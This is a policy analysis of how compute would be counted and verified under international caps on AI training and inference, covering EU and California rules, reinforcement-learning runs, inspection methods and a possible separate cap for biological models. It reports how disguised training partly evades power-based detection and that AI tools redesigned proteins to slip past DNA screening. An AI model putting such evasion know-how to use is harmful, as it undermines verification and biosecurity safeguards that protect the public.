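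The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count compute under the AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. When checking whether a model passes the threshold for systemic risk, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to its capabilities. This includes compute used to privately generate text for training, even text they discard. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. The guidelines also exclude compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model used for distillation.

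California's law is much shorter. It counts compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), but does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

The differences can be large. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses another 10²⁴ to generate private training data with it, and trains a small model on that data with 10²⁴. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's total is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's, it is 2 × 10²⁴, one twenty-sixth as much, and under a narrow reading of SB 53 it is only 10²⁴. Aguirre's figure better reflects how much compute contributed to the small model's abilities, but the Commission's is easier to calculate, especially for a developer that did not train the large model itself.

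None of these rules would work unchanged for a yearly cap, because they assign compute to models, and several models can share the same compute. If a developer fine-tunes a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model into ten versions, using 10²² FLOP for each, the ten totals under Aguirre's rule add up to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed only 9.1 × 10²⁴. A yearly cap would have to count each operation once, in the year it happened. It would also have to include discarded trials. Otherwise developers could do any amount of experimental training outside the cap, and inspectors would need to know why a developer had dropped each model.

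Another difficulty is that a company might run a chatbot for a year, count the compute as inference, and later train a new model on some of the answers. The parties to the agreement would have to decide whether to move that compute into the training total and, if so, whether to move all of it or only the compute behind the answers the company used.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. That margin is tolerable for a rule that only triggers extra duties, but it would be too loose for a yearly cap on training, because it is three times the largest transfer in the earlier example of limited exchange.

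### A reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning is a hard case because most of the operations can go into generating text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then gives the model 10 million problems, and the model writes 64 attempts at each, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. A grading model with 10 billion parameters scores the attempts, and the developer trains the main model on the best eight for each problem.

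| Part of the work | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Aguirre | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9.00 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating all the attempts | 1.28 | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Scoring the attempts | 0.13 | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Training on the best attempts | 0.48 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the grading model | 0.90 | Counts | Does not count | Probably does not count |
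| Total | | 11.8 | 10.9 | 10.9, or 9.5 on a narrow reading |

Under Aguirre's rule, even the rejected attempts count, because a program rather than a person rejected them and a different result from any of them could have changed which ones the developer used. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data also counts them, but the Commission explicitly excludes the training of reward models, which grade the attempts. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning without defining where that begins. The natural reading covers the attempts, since the model would have nothing to learn from without them, but a developer could argue that only the training on the best attempts modifies the model.

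This model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only because the compute used for the attempts counts toward the total. If every part of the work used ten times as much compute, the model would be above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP under one reading of SB 53 and below it under the other.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves some of the same doubt. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and it lists reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as examples, but it doesn't specify whether generating the attempts is part of that process. The answer would determine whether a reinforcement-learning run a tenth the size of this one, on a model that predates the treaty, stays within the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. The training step alone would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit. Generating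 and scoring the attempts would bring the total to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over it.

Under separate yearly caps, the definition of training would determine which cap covers three-quarters of the reinforcement-learning compute. If training means only changing the model's parameters, about 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls under the training cap and 1.4 × 10²⁴ under the inference cap. If it means everything done in order to change them, all 1.9 × 10²⁴ falls under the training cap. The broad definition is closer to what a training cap is meant to limit, but it is harder to check than the narrow one, because generating an attempt for training and answering a customer involve the same kind of computation.

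### No laboratory test for a FLOP

Ozone inspectors don't have this problem with most controlled chemicals. If they doubt the label on a cylinder of CFC-12, a laboratory can test a sample, and the result doesn't depend on what the owner plans to do with the gas.

A closer parallel is the ozone treaty's exemption for feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. Carbon tetrachloride used as feedstock is the same substance as carbon tetrachloride sold as a solvent, so governments can't tell which it is by testing a sample and have to rely on records of where it went. Likewise, inspectors can't tell from generated text alone whether it is meant for reinforcement learning, so they would also have to rely on records of where it went.

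Ordinary training leaves physical traces. A model processes its training data in a forward pass, much as it processes a user's prompt. Training then adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. When many chips train one model together, they also have to exchange those adjustments.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and make sure there is no undeclared work. The available methods differ in which of these two tasks they help with and in how much they require inspectors to trust the operator.

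### Declarations and re-running

The simplest method is to have operators declare what their chips are doing. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. However, each set of records covers only one company, and chips that developers own and run themselves are left out. The records are also reliable only if the company keeps them honestly.

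Inspectors could test declarations by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. The operator would keep enough information to reproduce each job. Even a small sample can be effective. If 300 segments of declared work are false and inspectors re-run 1% of all segments, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. The extra compute would be about 1% of the total.

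Re-running declared work shows that it is real, but inspectors must also account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.3 million chip-hours a month, and inspectors can verify 95% of those hours. In the other 365,000 chip-hours, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at half of full speed. That is below the draft treaty's limit on an ordinary training run but more than six times its limit on post-training, so inspectors need more complete records to enforce the lower limit.

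This method comes closest to settling the reinforcement-learning case, because inspectors who re-run the training step can see which text went into it and ask where the text came from. But they have to re-run it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak models or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to defeat this check. They give no measured accuracy for the method.

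### Network traffic

Training across many chips needs much more communication than inference does. For the model in the example, one full set of adjustments takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a 10,000-token answer takes up a few tens of kilobytes.

Inspectors could use this difference by attaching devices that record the data passing between chips, then comparing the record with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think such network taps could fit existing hardware, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. Nobody has yet shown that a tap can confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.

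The other option is to let chips communicate freely within a group of 128 but allow so little data in or out that the group can exchange text but can't train with other groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. The limit would become less reliable if developers learned to train with less communication. It also wouldn't stop a group from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since those leave as text.

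### Power measurements

Three studies tested whether power use and similar signals reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe on the power supply of a single H200 and found that training was easiest to recognise when the model's parameters change. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined what a single meter for a whole facility could detect. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly.

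| Study | Measurement | Test | Result for undisguised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power to one chip, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to a facility, at least twice a second | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

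These results are better than earlier assessments suggested. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured the rate of false alarms when detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues reported a rate in October, but their data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Their method also relies on a regular rhythm in power use, which some other workloads share.

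Even a low rate of false alarms burdens inspectors when nearly all the work is legitimate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. In a data centre with 1,000 such jobs a day and ten hidden training runs, it would raise about 31 false alarms and ten true ones. Kimpson and colleagues' 1% false-alarm rate applies to five-minute periods, so a single facility with no hidden training would trigger about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a second method to tell false alarms from true ones.

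Disguised training is harder to detect. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult workloads. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest ones. In small experiments, this disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%, so a country using it would get only about a quarter to a half of the usual benefit from its chips.

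Inspectors could set a classifier to flag workloads as training more readily, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to prefer this. The change would catch more disguised runs but also raise more false alarms.

Separate yearly caps would also require inspectors to measure how much training took place, not just whether any did, and these studies did not test that. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs. If its error rates applied equally to compute, a country that used 10 of its 100 units for training would appear to have used 12.6. Inspectors could correct for this if the error rates were stable, but they change with the mix of work and with any attempt to disguise it.

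Reinforcement learning remains the hard case. Rahman and Tajdari list their ordinary training runs as supervised training, training spread across several chips, and fine-tuning, with no separate category for reinforcement learning. Even a perfect sensor would probably identify the generation of attempts as inference, because physically it is inference. Power measurements could therefore help enforce the narrow definition of training, but not the broad one.

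### Meters inside the chip

A meter built into the chip could count operations directly. Ansari describes one design that would put as many as 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each tracking how much more computation the chip's owner was allowed. Together, the circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it could count operations and also monitor instructions and data. Only the second design could help much with classification, because a count of operations doesn't reveal their purpose.

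H100s already have counters for operations and memory use, but these were designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are likewise reliable only if the hardware protects them from tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

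### Why the draft treaty starts with inspectors

Scher and colleagues' draft allows for all these methods but starts with human inspectors. Operators would have to accept continuous on-site verification, which would initially include physical access to the chips. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

Inspectors have to be on site mainly because remote monitoring isn't yet secure. An owner could interfere with a chip's reports or not install the necessary updates. Scher and colleagues expect secure chips to take two to five more years to develop, although adding the technology to existing chips might take only one or two if governments were already tracking those chips. Until then, inspectors have to count the chips, check the cables, and install and guard cameras and meters in person.

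Physical access also gives inspectors a fallback when they can't establish what a group of chips is doing. The draft then requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This check is easier to understand than a classifier's estimate.

The draft cites precedents for stationing inspectors permanently on site. The American nuclear regulator stations two at every commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Resident inspectors are therefore the most ready to use of these methods, but no one has measured their accuracy in data centres. They can't tell what operation a chip is running by looking at it, so they are mostly useful for making the other measurements trustworthy. They may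 also be least welcome where suspicion is greatest. At facilities that are sensitive for national security, the draft allows less physical access and relies more on automated checks.

An agreement with separate caps could use a milder penalty for poor evidence than switching chips off. It could count any work that an operator can't prove is inference towards the training cap. If a country used 55 units for inference but could verify only 90% of them, the other 5.5 would count as training. This would give the operator, who has the records, a reason to make verification easier. But the rule would be unfair to operators whose honest work resembles training, and it wouldn't catch the generation of training data if inspectors accepted that as ordinary inference.

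### What a single cap would require

Inspectors enforcing a single cap can skip this classification, because they only have to count chips or operations. If the cap applies to operations and secure meters aren't ready, they can roughly estimate the count from electricity use, which facilities already measure.

A single cap avoids disputes about synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and it exposes less of an operator's work to foreign inspectors.

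But it does nothing about undeclared chips, which may be the greater problem. Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of an agreement would fail first as violations came to require less compute. They expect monitoring inside known facilities to keep working fairly well, since inspectors can watch each chip and shut down a facility as a last resort. They expect finding hidden facilities to become much harder, because small ones look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to search. Hidden data centres would be as much of a problem for a single cap as for separate caps.

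## Does specialised compute, such as biological modelling, need its own cap?

As well as capping training and inference separately, an agreement could divide compute by subject, with a separate cap for models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Biology is the main candidate because a model that helps researchers design medicines might also help someone design a pathogen or a toxin.

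### One total for one kind of harm

Adding up weighted amounts makes sense if everything in the total contributes to the same harm. Chlorine and bromine both destroy ozone, so a single number can roughly express each chemical's damage. An ozone-weighted cap would have let countries make unlimited amounts of HFCs, so HFCs have their own groups and weights.

Biological compute may be a similar case. Suppose AI creates two dangers, engineered pathogens and loss of human control. To use invented numbers, a unit of general compute adds 1 unit to each danger, while a unit of biological compute adds 1,000 units to the danger from pathogens and nothing to the danger of losing control. If a pooled cap gives biological compute a weight of 1,000, a country that gives up one biological unit can use 1,000 more general units. The danger from pathogens stays the same, but the danger of losing control rises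 by 1,000. If the weight is only 10, the country can exchange ten general units for one biological unit, which raises the danger from pathogens by 990. One weight can be right for both dangers only if biological compute is riskier than general compute by the same factor for each.

Governments sometimes put unlike harms on one scale, such as expected deaths. With good estimates, they could weight biological compute under a shared cap so that trading it for other compute kept total expected harm constant. No such estimates exist for AI, so a separate cap for biological compute, like the ozone treaty's separate group for methyl bromide, would avoid having to guess the weight.

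Biological models also have fewer other protections. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models, including some frontier language models. It found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models but only 1.4% of the rest. Developers had released the weights of about 23% of all the models. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download and modify it, and it is too late to control how it was trained.

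Some of these models can already design working biological systems. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) describes how researchers used Evo 2, a DNA model, to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

### The 2023 order's lower threshold

The closest precedent for separate treatment is the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, instead of the usual 10²⁶, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers above either threshold had to report on their cybersecurity and on tests for dangerous behaviour. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones.

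Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from China, used six times as much compute as the biological threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of the largest general models but left biological models to a separate survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

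The order only required reports, so it is a precedent for looking at biological models sooner but not for capping them.

### How much compute biology uses

The European Commission report *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) analysed the training compute of 150 biological models and found that Evo 2 used the most. Basecamp Research, a biotechnology company, says its own DNA model, EDEN, used slightly less than Evo 2. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* estimates that Evo 2 used about twice as much compute as the protein model ESM3 and 150 times as much as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

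| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2023 biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22.5 |
| EDEN | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | 19.5 |
| ESM3 | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | about 6 × 10²³ | 6 |
| AlphaFold | about 1.5 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| Median of the 150 models | 2.65 × 10²⁰ | 0.003 |

Training the 150 models took a mean of 6.3 × 10²² FLOP each, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is less than a single training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count matched an H100 and ran at half speed, together they could repeat all 150 training runs in about 16 minutes, or 0.003% of a year.

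This figure leaves out inference, failed experiments, companies' private models and published models without compute estimates. But even if the true amount were a hundred times larger, biology's share would be only 0.3%.

A pooled cap would therefore do almost nothing to limit biological modelling. A country with a yearly pool of 10²⁷ FLOP could train ten models the size of Evo 2 by cutting its other compute by about 2%. If inspectors could measure the total only to within 2%, the country could train almost nine such models within the margin of error.

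Weighting biological compute more heavily would create a different problem. If a pool used the 1,000-fold ratio between the order's two thresholds as the weight, a laboratory could give up one biological model of 10²³ FLOP and use the freed allowance for a general model of 10²⁶ FLOP. Evo 2 would count as 2.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the country's whole pool.

A cap within a cap, as in SALT II, would work better. Biological training could count towards both the overall training cap and a lower cap of its own. Each FLOP cut from biological training would then free only one FLOP for other training, and cutting other training would never raise the biological cap.

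The growth rate of biology's share is less clear. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that the compute used by the largest biological models had grown 9.4-fold a year, and they think some models could soon approach 10²⁵ FLOP. On that trend, the largest model would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP about eight months after Evo 2's release in February 2025. But EDEN, released almost a year after Evo 2, used slightly less compute. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also describe rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown.

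Epoch AI (2026) concludes that data supply and quality seem to limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), the open-source model Boltz-1 was comparable to AlphaFold 3 six months after AlphaFold 3's release, with a quarter of the training compute. Basecamp Research (2026) also points mainly to data, reporting that abilities jump as biological datasets grow larger and richer. A biological cap in FLOP would therefore limit the number of large runs, but it might not limit the capability of the best model.

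### Protecting useful science

A separate basket could also protect biological research from having to compete with general AI for allowances. If allowances are scarce and tradable, they go to whoever can pay the most. Universities produce most published biological models, and few of them could outbid a company that sells AI services to millions.

A reserve for science of 10²⁵ FLOP a year would take only 1% of a national pool of 10²⁷ FLOP. One year's reserve would cover all 150 models in the European analysis, which were released over several years.

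Limits on individual training runs can also block narrow models. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have ruled out both Evo 2 and EDEN, unless inspectors could grant exemptions. Both took less compute to train than gpt-oss-120b, which used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Public money is also going into this research. *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (Biohub, October 2026) announced that the research organisation Biohub, US government agencies and several technology companies had committed $1.8 billion to biological data for AI, aimed at understanding and treating disease. It would make little sense for governments to pay for the data and then let the price of compute allowances keep researchers from using it.

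However, a basket large enough to protect science would be too large to limit danger. Training a model the size of Evo 2 would use less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP reserve, which leaves room for several dangerous models alongside the useful ones. An agreement could reserve compute for biology as a whole but require approval for training on especially hazardous data. This would restrict the data that creates the danger rather than biology in general. The training data for Evo 2 and the public version of ESM3 already excluded some sequences from viruses and other pathogens.

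### General models that have learned biology

The strongest objection to a biological cap is that general models are starting to outperform specialised ones on some of the same tasks. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid, a building block of proteins. Tu then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model has learned about real protein sequences.

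| Model | Type | Accuracy on real proteins minus shuffled ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| All GPT and Gemini models tested | General | below 3 |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model in the test. Tu concludes that the latest Claude models learned from large numbers of protein sequences, because they did better on protein families with more known members, even when no scientific papers had discussed the family. The models also succeeded on proteins that became public only in August 2026, after their training data ended.

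Predicting an amino acid is much less than designing a working protein, let alone a dangerous one, and the GPT and Gemini results show that general models don't automatically learn to predict amino acids well. But Fable 5.2 was the best protein predictor in the test, and the biological cap would not cover it if it counted as a general model.

Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that all the protein sequences then known came to about 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might use ten trillion tokens, so it could include all of those sequences and they would make up only 14% of its data. About 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its training would go to proteins, which is 14 times the order's biological threshold, but under the order's wording it would not have counted as a biological model.

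An agreement could close this gap by dividing each run in proportion to its data. In the example, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count towards the biological cap. But inspectors would then need access to the training data, which developers guard closely. Chip measurements would help little, because many biological models use the same basic design as language models. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat virology papers, which are ordinary text but may teach a model as much about viruses as viral genomes do.

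A biological cap would also need a rule for fine-tuned models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database are modified versions of earlier ones. If a developer fine-tunes a general model on proteins, the cap could count only the compute used for fine-tuning or all the compute used to train the model.

Inference is even harder to divide by subject. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that around 950 general AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does. The agents did most of the work on their own. A cap on training biological models would not have covered the compute used in the search.

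A biological cap would also require inspecting many more places. Of 155 biological models with hardware records, three-quarters used nine chips or fewer. At half of full speed, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities could reach the order's 10²³ FLOP in under five months. Inspectors could watch only models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but then the cap would cover just a few known models. None of the numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is specific to a field such as biology.

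Governments can also act later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical DNA. The 2023 order introduced screening of DNA orders for federally funded research, and Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan bill to make such screening mandatory. Screening applies whichever kind of model produced the design. But Aharony also cites work in which AI tools redesigned 72 proteins of concern to get past existing screening, so it isn't a complete substitute for controlling models.

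### Evidence on whether the cap would bind

The most useful experiment would compare four systems on the same harmless design tasks: a large biological model, a small one, a general model alone, and a general model that can use the small one as a tool. Researchers would have to make the designs in a laboratory to see which worked. If the general model with the small tool did as well as the large biological model, a cap on large biological runs would not limit the most capable systems. If the large biological model did much better, the cap would limit them.

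In a second experiment, researchers could train biological models with different amounts of compute on the same data, then with the same compute on different amounts of data. This would show whether a FLOP cap would limit what the models can do or whether a rule about data would work better.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is developing tests for the European Commission that compare frontier models with human experts. But Aharony finds much less published work that directly measures the dangerous abilities of specialised models.

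Governments would also need to know how much biological compute companies use now. Epoch AI found estimates of training compute for only a small subset of the 1,196 models in its dataset, and it knows little about the models that drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. Frontier developers would have to disclose what share of their training data is biological. Without these figures, negotiators could set a biological cap far above current use, or so low that it stopped research they meant to protect.
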